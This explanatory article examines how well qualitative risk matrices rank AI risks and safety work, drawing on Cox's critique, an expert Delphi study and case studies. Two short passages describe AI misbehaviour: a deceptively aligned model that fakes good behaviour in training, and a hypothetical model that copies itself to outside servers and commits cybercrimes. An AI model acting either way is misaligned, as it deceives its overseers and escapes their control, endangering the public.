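# How reliable are qualitative risk matrices for judging AI safety portfolios?

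## What is a risk matrix, and where does AI safety use one?

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk level, such as "low" or "high", to each combination of a likelihood category and a severity category. One axis runs from unlikely to likely, and the other from mild harm to catastrophe. Governments, armed forces, companies and standards bodies use these tables to decide which dangers need attention first. The United Kingdom publishes one in its National Risk Register, an official account of the main threats and hazards facing the country.

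Risk matrices are appealing because a group can fill one in quickly, without a long record of past accidents, and the result fits on one page. The modest need for data is important in AI safety because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, write that risk managers often use a matrix as a prompt to think through what might happen and what they could do about it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended risk matrices to companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. They also warned that the techniques they reviewed would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes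 most analysis of catastrophic AI risk as still qualitative, and therefore hard to use for setting priorities or thresholds. In two online experiments with 2,699 participants, Sutherland and colleagues also found that a matrix did not always present risks more clearly than a short paragraph of text.

### A small matrix for two AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks, including people using AI to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and AI systems spreading false information. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own.

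The first step is to choose categories. For severity, the example uses three of the study's five levels. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm means up to a million deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion. The study also describes each level for harms without a natural unit, such as damage to democratic norms. The likelihood bands and the levels in the cells are invented for illustration.

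| Likelihood by 2030 | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 15%) | Medium | High | Very high |
| Medium (5% to 15%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Low (below 5%) | Low | Low | Medium |

The next step is to place each risk on the matrix. Assuming nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards, the experts on average gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and false information a 12.8% chance. Weapons and cyberattacks therefore go in the top right cell, which is rated "very high". False information goes one row lower, in a cell rated "high".

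A matrix also needs a rule for what to do at each risk level. Suppose that a "very high" risk requires new safeguards at once, while a "high" one requires a plan and a responsible manager. Once the safeguards are in place, the organisation rates the risk again. The experts also put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% in a future where governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. That estimate moves the risk down one row, to "high".

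Different likelihood categories would have changed the result. The National Risk Register has a likelihood band from 5% to 25%, which would put both risks in the same cell. The table would then not show the effect of a set of safeguards that nearly halves the chance of catastrophe. Critics have worked out the mathematics of such errors in detail. The severity categories also cause problems. After pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial floor for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels.

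The example also put each risk in a single column, although either risk could end in anything from a nuisance to a disaster. Saeri and colleagues instead had each expert divide 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, because, they argued, a single category hides how unsure the expert is.

### Scales, and risk as probability times harm

Probabilities and deaths lie on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a 20% chance is twice a 10% chance and 2,000 deaths are twice 1,000. "Low, medium, high" is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the items but not the distances between them. Replacing the words with 1, 2 and 3 does not change this. On the severity scale above, one step up from "substantial" moves the upper limit from 99 casualties to a million deaths. Koessler and Schuett conclude that two risks in the lowest priority class do not necessarily add up to one risk in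 the class above.

Averages on an ordinal scale can mislead in the same way. On the Delphi study's five-point severity scale, weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 and false information averaged 3.44, even though the experts thought the first was considerably more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Many matrices combine a numerical scale with an ordinal one. In the National Risk Register, each likelihood category covers a range of probabilities about five times higher than the one below it, while the impact categories are only ordinal. Sutherland and colleagues call such a matrix semi-qualitative, and use "quantitative" only for a matrix with numbers on both axes.

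Behind the two axes stands a definition of risk. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, take theirs from the European Union's AI Act: risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability × harm

Expected loss is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected loss of 10 deaths. If every catastrophe in the example killed exactly one million people, the expected losses would be 210,000 deaths from weapons and cyberattacks, and 128,000 from false information. The first risk would then be about 1.6 times the second, a comparison that ordinal labels can't support.

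Expected loss leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. An engineer may know from thousands of tests that a valve fails one time in five, while a panel of experts may offer guesses between 1% and 60% that average 20%. The formula uses 20% in both cases, though a little more evidence could change the panel's figure a lot. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is like the panel's figure. Its 95% interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, covers only the average; individual experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Some risk managers prefer to define risk in terms of uncertainty. The international standard ISO 31000, which Koessler and Schuett cite, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

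### Three related forms in AI safety

AI safety uses risk matrices in the strict sense. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) comes close to the textbook form. It rates the likelihood and severity of the ways a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) can fail, using severity levels adapted from the US Department of Defense. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and one of the code's examples pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

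Three other forms play a larger part in judgements about safety work, and each shares only some features with a risk matrix.

A method-scenario table lists safety methods in its rows and conditions in its columns, and each cell records whether the method would work under that condition. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) includes such a table for seven alignment methods, which are techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. One row is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. One column is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share human goals. The cell for this pair has a cross, meaning the method would not work, because a pretending model could earn good ratings in training and misbehave later. The table is not a risk matrix, because it doesn't give the probability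 of each condition or the amount of harm that would result. It resembles one in that its grades are coarse and readers can easily compare its rows.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do at each level. The levels are usually capability thresholds, which are descriptions of an AI ability that calls for stated safeguards once a model reaches it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies currently rely on such thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and ties them to a heightened risk of "severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework at 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because it found neither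 a probability nor a quantitative definition of severity.

Such a framework places a model on a single scale rather than in a grid. Like a matrix, it has ordered levels with actions attached, and the actions can be costly. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, as its models reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

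A scoring grid is a table in which judges grade or score items on several criteria. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate areas of technical safety research, from a list of 105, on two five-point scales. For "importance", experts rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion. For "tractability", they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. Nine experts rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents, and their averages of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability gave it a promise score of 19.70.

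This grid rates remedies, and neither axis is the likelihood of a harm, although its two axes and combined score make it look more like a risk matrix than the other two forms do. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a similar exercise, in which experts judged how effective various safety measures would be in each of four risk areas. The experts agreed most widely on safety incident reports and the sharing of security information.

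### Portfolios and defence in depth

A safety portfolio is the set of safety methods or research projects that a funder, a developer or a whole field pursues together. For example, a foundation might divide $10 million among tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for supervising AI systems and test environments for groups of AI agents. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a similar mix for the first two years. A portfolio's value can differ from the combined value of its projects, because two excellent projects may do the same job while a weaker third covers a danger that neither of them addresses.

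Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai give the example of nuclear power, where operators make the plant reliable in normal running, watch it for faults, and prepare an emergency response in case both measures fail. People often picture the protections as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through only where the holes line up. A portfolio does not necessarily have this structure. For example, ten projects that all refine one training method may together provide only one layer of protection.

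### Reliability, validity and three kinds of decision

Measurement specialists call a rating reliable if different judges, or the same judge on different days, give the same answer, and valid if that answer is right. This sense of "reliable" is narrower than the everyday one, which means that people can trust the rating. Suppose five reviewers all place false information in the "medium" row, and do so again a month later. Their rating is reliable, but it is wrong if the true chance of catastrophe is 2%. If the reviewers instead scatter over all three rows, they cannot all be right, although their average may still be close to the truth.

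In AI safety, reliability is much easier to measure than accuracy. Researchers can compare judges' answers today, but they can't check a forecast for 2030 until then, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 21% was a good estimate. Growing agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, since experts who read one another's answers may converge on a mistake. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists without a track record in forecasting. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records.

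How good a grid must be depends on its use. The least demanding use is screening, which means separating items that deserve a closer look from those that don't. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they set apart eight research areas that experts thought were highly important but beyond the reach of a two-year, $10 million grant. A screening mistake does limited damage if someone checks the borderline cases.

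Ranking requires more precision because small differences in score can change the order. The top area in the same survey, the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If one of the three experts who rated importance had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have fallen to about 19.8 and the area would have dropped from first place to third. The survey team asks readers to treat the results as directional.

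To choose a set of methods, a funder needs to know how they work together, which a list of separate scores does not show. A table that marks each method with a tick or a cross under each scenario is crude, but it may have an advantage here over a finely numbered ranking, because the funder can look along the columns for two methods that do not fail under the same condition.

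## What errors do coarse categories cause?

Screening and ranking work only if higher ratings go with larger risks. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) defined risk as frequency multiplied by severity, examined the mathematics of typical matrices, and found that they often break this rule. By then, national and international standards had helped spread matrices to fields as different as counter-terrorism and highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

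### Range compression

Suppose one cell of a matrix holds every risk with a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and at least 1,000 deaths. A 1.1% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected loss of 11 deaths a year. A 9% chance of a million deaths has an expected loss of 90,000. The second expected loss is about 8,000 times the first, yet both risks get the same rating, an error Cox calls range compression.

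A greater fear of large disasters can't justify the tie here, because the second risk is both more likely and deadlier than the first. It can justify some other departures from expected loss, since a government may reasonably fear one huge disaster more than many small accidents with the same total toll.

Most of the gap comes from the severity category, which has no upper limit. The Delphi study's severity scale has the same weakness. Its "severe" level covers a 10,000-fold range of deaths, and its "catastrophic" level has no upper limit. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian takeover, which they class as catastrophic, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also compare their results with forecasting tournaments, one of which defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. Estimates in that tournament ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far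 below the 10% or more that their panel gave for 18 of 24 risks. The tournaments had different participants, so the definition explains only part of the difference, but a reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" can't tell which kind of event the estimate covers.

Likelihood bands compress risks too, though less. The National Risk Register's 5% to 25% band would contain all five of the AI risks with the highest average severity in the Delphi study. One of these is competitive dynamics, in which AI developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The experts thought pragmatic safeguards would cut its chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7%, but the risk would stay in the same band. A project that cut another risk from 5.1% to 4.9% would move it down a band. A funder who counted changes of band would prefer that project, although the safeguards against competitive dynamics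 would remove about fifty times as much probability. Cox concluded that the categories in a matrix are no basis for allocating resources among countermeasures.

Boundaries between categories can also bias people's estimates. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for military projects, warns that experts who know the layout of a matrix may choose, consciously or not, a likelihood or severity that attracts less scrutiny from managers. Under a car-safety standard described in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), moving a borderline case from the strictest level to the next one down can also halve the work of developing a product.

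The Ministry of Defence also describes "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one safety issue into several accidents, each with a lower apparent risk. In the example matrix for AI risks above, a 12% chance of catastrophe gets a "high" rating. If an analyst divides it into three separate routes to catastrophe with a 4% chance each, the matrix shows three "medium" risks, although the total danger is unchanged. AI risk categories can be split in many ways. For example, Saeri and colleagues point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools.

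### How many pairs can a matrix put in order?

A risk matrix gives two risks in the same category the same rank. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, "less than 10%") of randomly selected pairs of hazards.

The result depends on what "randomly selected" means. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that explains the paper, assumes that each hazard's probability and severity are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A two-by-two matrix with both axes divided at 0.5 shows why so few comparisons are certain under that assumption. Hazards in the lower half of both axes are rated "low", those in the upper half of both "high", and the rest "medium".

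A quarter of the hazards fall in each cell. In three pairs out of eight, both hazards have the same rating, so the matrix doesn't rank them. In half of all pairs, one hazard is medium and the other is not. The order of these pairs is uncertain because products in the medium cells range from 0 to 0.5, overlapping those in the low cell (up to 0.25) and the high cell (from 0.25). The order is certain to be right only in the remaining one pair in eight, where one hazard is high and the other is low.

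Cox's figure can easily make risk matrices look less reliable than they are, because "unambiguously" excludes every comparison that might be wrong, including those that happen to be right. In the two-by-two example, half of the pairs are uncertain, and about nine in ten of those come out in the right order. However, users can't tell from the matrix which ones are wrong.

Real hazards don't spread evenly over a risk matrix. If a list contains mainly unlikely catastrophes, most of them will fall in the same corner and get the same rating. A mix of trivial hazards and likely disasters would be much easier to sort, but few organisations would need a matrix to sort it.

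### Where red cells may lie

Cox then looked for conditions that would make a matrix at least roughly match the quantitative risks. Users commonly colour the cells green, yellow and red, from lowest to highest priority. His first condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. His second, betweenness, requires a risk that grows gradually in probability and severity to pass through another colour on its way from green to red.

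These modest requirements severely restrict the layout, because they prevent red and green cells from sharing an edge. On a graph of probability against severity, risks with the same expected loss (probability times severity) lie on a curve that slopes downward, since a more severe harm must be less likely to give the same product. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so these curves cut across them. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve through that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which the requirements rule out.

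A red cell also cannot lie in the bottom row or the left-hand column if the axes start at zero. The bottom row includes risks with almost no chance of happening, and the left-hand column includes harms of almost no severity. The product of probability and severity for these risks can be smaller than for many risks in the green corner.

Ideally, risks of equal size would also have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, because each curve passes through several cells, so Cox required it only for red and green. With all three conditions in place, the whole left-hand column and bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row can't contain any red. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours and equal bands, only one layout remains:

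| Probability | Severity 0–33 | Severity 33–66 | Severity 66–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66–100% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 33–66% | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–33% | Green | Green | Green |

Even this layout allows errors around the yellow cells. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm is green, although its probability times its severity is 0.30. A 34% chance of a harm of 0.34 is yellow, although its product is only about 0.12. The table also can't separate the five most severe AI risks in the Delphi study. Each has less than a 33% chance of causing a catastrophe, so all five would be green even in the right-hand column.

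Designers can avoid that result by using narrower bands for small probabilities, or by colouring rare catastrophes red and accepting some inconsistency. Many seem to have chosen colours without checking the consequences. A review of oil industry practice, reported in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, found that most of the papers it examined used colour schemes in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

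### How a matrix can do worse than a coin

Cox's most damaging criticism of risk matrices is that they can produce ranking reversals, in which the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating. Cox showed that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more severe hazards are also rarer, reversals can be common enough that a decision-maker would do better to choose at random.

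Take the two-by-two matrix again, and suppose that every hazard on a list obeys the rule

frequency = 0.75 − severity

The table follows seven hazards along this line.

| Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
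| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

A hazard on this line is rated low when its severity and frequency are both at most 0.5, which happens when severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. Its risk, the product of the two, is 0.125 at either end of that range and peaks at about 0.141 in the middle. Everywhere else on the line, one value is above 0.5, so the hazard is rated medium, but the other value is small enough to keep the product below 0.125. Every medium hazard therefore has a smaller risk than every low one. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a medium and a low hazard would be wrong every time, while a coin flip would be right half the time.

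This result depends on where the hazards lie in relation to the cell boundaries, as well as on the negative correlation. With the rule frequency = 1.25 − severity, the correlation is just as strong, but the line passes through the high cell instead of the low one. The products in the high cell lie between 0.375 and 0.391, and those in the medium cells lie below 0.375, so the matrix puts every pair with different ratings in the right order. Knowing that severe hazards are rarer is therefore a reason to check a matrix, but it doesn't establish that the matrix misranks them.

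Reversals also occur in single pairs of hazards, without any pattern across a list. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, rated with a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, "frequent". The small spill has "negligible" severity and gets a medium rating, while the ten-pound spill has at least "marginal" severity and gets a high one. But over a week the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times the loss from the large one. The ratings are reversed because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week fall in the same category as one.

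The example matrix for AI risks can produce a much larger error. A 90% chance of one death, an expected loss of 0.9 deaths, is rated "medium" because it falls in the "high" likelihood row and the "substantial" column. A 4% chance of 900,000 deaths, an expected loss of 36,000 deaths, is rated "low" because it falls in the "low" row and the "severe" column. Better colours would not fully solve the problem while one severity level covers such a wide range of deaths.

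### A test on blood-borne infections

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's problem in real data on infections that patients can catch from donated blood. After many people caught HIV and hepatitis C from transfusions, researchers had made a concerted effort to estimate how often blood carried various infections. Vatanpour and colleagues also expected a negative correlation between frequency and severity, because safety measures tend to make the most serious harms rarer.

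The team listed 12 infections, with Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ran from less than one in a million to 90%, so the team used categories that mostly rose in tenfold steps. They scored each infection's severity between 10 and 100,000, using criteria from the UK's National Health Service. They then compared each infection's place in the matrix with its frequency multiplied by its severity.

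The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more severe infections were always rarer. This met Cox's condition. The matrix also showed strong range compression, with calculated risks in the "low" category running from 0.003 to 3, a 1,000-fold spread.

Yet the reversal between the categories appeared only after the team added artificial data points. In the real data, Epstein-Barr virus was rated medium, and its calculated risk of 90 was higher than that of every infection rated low. The list had few hazards in the middle of the frequency range, so the team fitted a curve to the 12 infections and used it to generate four more points in the gap. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50. Both risks were lower than that of TT virus, a common infection with very low severity, which was rated low and had a calculated risk of 3.

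Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in their data. They advised against abandoning matrices entirely. They thought a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it, and that analysts should first consider whether the severe hazards on their list are also the rare ones.

The study is only partly reassuring, because it covers 12 hazards in one field and its standard of truth was partly a matter of judgement. The frequencies came from health data, but the team assigned each severity category a power of ten. With a severity of 100,000 for HIV and 100 for Epstein-Barr virus, Epstein-Barr virus came out as a risk 900 times larger than HIV. Judging HIV to be a million times worse than Epstein-Barr virus, instead of a thousand times, would reverse that order.

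### Do AI risks follow the dangerous pattern?

More severe AI harms seem to be less likely. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people every day, while forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) places accidents from advanced AI on a spectrum from small and frequent to rare and catastrophic. At one end, a consumer suffers a minor harm after taking faulty advice from a model. At the other, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

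That scheme leaves out accidents that are both small and infrequent because they are of least concern. Most risk lists do the same, which helps create the negative correlation between frequency and severity, because any rare hazard left on the list must be severe. Successful safety work strengthens the correlation by making severe harms less frequent. A carefully screened list of AI risks, in a field with some working safeguards, may therefore be closer to Cox's bad case than an unfiltered list.

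*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems that act on a user's behalf, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident are apparently rising. A typical case in 2022 was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2026 the cases included a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. The paper warns that losses could become heavy-tailed, with rare, extreme events accounting for most of the expected loss. Then a mistake in the "rare and severe" corner of a matrix could outweigh accurate ratings in all the other cells.

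Heavy tails also complicate Cox's standard for what counts as an error. A single loss could dwarf the rest of an insurer's business, so the insurer has good reason to rate a rare catastrophe above a frequent nuisance with the same expected loss. Ball and Watt, whose criticisms of risk matrices Vatanpour and colleagues discuss, object more generally that good decisions depend on far more than likelihood and consequence. Some of the reversals that Cox counts as errors may therefore reflect a deliberate preference. An organisation can defend such a preference more easily if it states it openly instead of leaving it implicit in the matrix's colours.

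For lists that contain only potential catastrophes, ties look like a bigger problem than reversals. The leading risks in the Delphi study have similar estimates, so they would often share a cell. Each risk also has a range of possible outcomes. An assessor who must choose one cell for false information could rate it as a frequent nuisance or an unlikely disaster, and that choice would affect whether likelihood and severity are negatively correlated across the list.

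Cox's pattern is plausible for AI, but nobody can yet test for it as Vatanpour and colleagues did for blood. Ziosi and colleagues observe that historical data are sparse or absent for AI risks with low probability and high severity. Without frequencies for these severe risks, no one can tell whether AI hazards follow a relationship between frequency and severity that makes a matrix misleading or one that doesn't.

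### What logarithmic categories repair

A common remedy is to make each category a fixed multiple of the one below it, for example ten times as large. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to show that such logarithmic axes separate hazards better when their sizes differ enormously. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace that traces how a chain of events could lead to harm. The paper recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data on new AI risks can't support precise probabilities.

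The UK Ministry of Defence notes that when both axes use tenfold bands, risk varies by a factor of 100 within one cell. For example, a cell for probabilities of 1% to 10% and tolls of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths covers expected losses from 10 to 1,000 deaths. That is still coarse, but it improves on the cell at the start of this section, which had no upper limit.

Tenfold bands also limit reversals. Cells along a falling diagonal all cover the same range of expected losses, so a designer can give each diagonal one rating. Neighbouring diagonals still overlap. A 9% chance of 900 deaths has an expected loss of 81 deaths, yet it falls one diagonal below a 1.1% chance of 1,100 deaths, which has an expected loss of about 12. The larger risk may get the lower rating, but it can't be more than ten times as large as the risk rated above it. In the example matrix for AI risks, the corresponding factor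 was 40,000.

These gains depend on every band having an upper limit, which is hard to arrange for AI. It would take ten tenfold bands to cover everything from a single death to the death of everyone alive, but the Ministry of Defence says matrices typically have three to eight bands on each axis. Harms without a natural unit have no obvious place on the scale. Tenfold bands also hide the effect of safeguards more often than narrower bands do. The Ministry recommends matrices for a coarse sift early in a project, but says they should not be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues.

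Readers also find logarithmic scales difficult. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs. Part of the difficulty with risk matrices comes from labelling categories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when each is five times the previous one. In the team's experiments, participants did better when the labels grew at the same rate as the risks, for instance 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge, where the team worked, combined such labels with cells that grow larger towards the high-risk corner, and the UK used this shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. People who used the improved matrix correctly answered 11 of 18 questions about comparing risks.

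## When may scores be multiplied or added?

Many organisations number the rows and columns of a risk matrix and multiply each cell's row and column numbers to get a risk score. The score depends on which numbers the designer chose as labels, even though the calculation resembles multiplying probability by harm.

Risk A is in the second likelihood category and the fourth severity category of a four-by-four matrix, and risk B is in the third category on both axes. The table shows the product of each risk's two labels under three numbering schemes.

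| Labels for the four categories | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | Tie |

All three schemes keep the categories in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Krisper explains that addition requires equal steps to stand for equal amounts, as they do in degrees Celsius, and that multiplication requires a ratio scale. He observes that few people would try to multiply "high risk" by "moderate impact", but that the same operation seems plausible once the words are assigned numbers.

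When one risk is more likely and another is more severe, the choice of numerical labels can affect which has the higher product. These are also the cases where people most need help from a score. If one risk is higher on both axes, its product is larger under any increasing set of positive labels.

The "promise" scores in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues have the same weakness, because each is the product of average answers on two five-point agreement scales. Suppose one research area averages 5.0 for importance and 3.0 for tractability, and another averages 3.8 and 3.9. The first area scores higher, at 15.0 to 14.8. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would lower every average by one point, and the second area would then score higher, at 8.1 to 8.0.

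### Three hazards on an oil well

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2013), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, found a similar reversal in an example from the oil industry. The example uses a six-by-six matrix to rate three things that can go wrong while drilling one section of a well. Most companies give the worst category the highest number, but some give it the lowest, so for them a small product means a large risk.

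| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Reversing the numbers moves the blowout from last place to first. Thomas and colleagues assumed typical costs of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million in another part of their analysis. At those costs, the expected losses are $1.2 million for lost fluid, $1.25 million for a well-control problem and $2.5 million for a blowout, so the more common numbering puts the three hazards in exactly the wrong order. The $50 million is a guess, because the top cost category has no upper limit, but a blowout has the largest expected loss at any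 cost above $25 million.

When two pairs of labels have the same sum, the more balanced pair has the larger product. For example, 3 × 5 is more than 2 × 6. Multiplication therefore ranks hazards that are moderate on both axes above hazards that are rare and extreme if 6 is the worst label, and below them if 1 is the worst. Many of the AI risks that worry safety researchers most are rare and extreme, so the common numbering, in which 6 is the worst, would tend to push them down a list.

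To see how the industry uses these scores, Thomas and colleagues also searched a database of petroleum engineering papers. Of the 527 results, they kept papers published since 2000 that recommended risk matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30 papers. Five used descending scores and 25 used ascending ones, and all 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions for a consistent layout. The sample shows how advocates of matrices build them, but not how often a company made a worse decision as a result.

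The team then tested how much the ranking depended on the limits of the categories. They kept the lowest probability category at 1% or less and made the upper limit of each later category a fixed multiple of the one before. The well-control problem ranked first with a multiple of 2.15, last with 2.20 and second with 2.25. The change from 2.15 to 2.20 moved one boundary from 9.9% to 10.6%, just past the 10% probability of a well-control problem, which lowered that hazard's likelihood score from 5 to 4. Swapping the ranks of lost fluid and well-control problems is harmless, since their expected losses are almost the same. But with a multiple of 2.25, the blowout came last, even though its expected loss is about twice that of either.

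A third test measured distortion with the "lie factor", which the graphic designer Edward Tufte devised for misleading charts. For a risk matrix, it divides the relative increase in the real quantity by the relative increase in the score:

lie factor = (change in value ÷ starting value) ÷ (change in score ÷ starting score)

In the drilling matrix, the third cost category has a midpoint of $625,000 and the fourth a midpoint of $3 million. The midpoint rises by 380%, while the score rises by 33%, from 3 to 4. The ratio of these increases, called the lie factor, is 11.4, where 1 would mean no distortion. Nine of the 30 papers gave enough figures to calculate it. Their average lie factors ranged from 1 to 745 for consequences and from 3 to 5,935 for probabilities.

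Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the work to petroleum engineers, some replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold answered that with a matrix people were "having the wrong conversation". The engineers' defence is reasonable for a matrix used to prompt discussion, but much weaker for a score used to decide which hazard gets money first.

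### A score from 1 to 64

At least one AI developer multiplies scores in its safety framework. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chip maker NVIDIA scores the hazards of its AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, includes the document among companies' published frameworks. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, using this formula:

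risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2, with 2 for the worst case, which is a hazard that is permanent, instantaneous, hidden or random. Possible scores range from 1 to 64.

Only 36 different scores can occur on what looks like a 64-point scale, and none lies between 48 and 64. The document's sample entry for disinformation starts with a score of 49, which no combination of ratings can produce, though that score may be only a placeholder.

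The formula also understates how much risks differ. It treats a "high probability" as four times a "very low" one, but if those words meant 50% and 0.1%, the true ratio would be 500. Severity depends only on how long a hazard lasts and how fast it starts, not on how many people it harms. On a natural reading, an accident that instantly kills one person has a severity of 4 (2 for permanent, 2 for instantaneous), while an engineered epidemic that gradually kills millions has a severity of 2.5, even though the document lists biological weapons among the hazards of frontier models.

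When observability is one of the multiplied scores, a severe hazard can rank below a milder one just because it is easier to detect. A highly probable, permanent and instantaneous hazard scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 if it is easy to detect and localised. A hazard with a low probability that starts instantly but soon passes scores higher, at 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20, if it is hidden and random.

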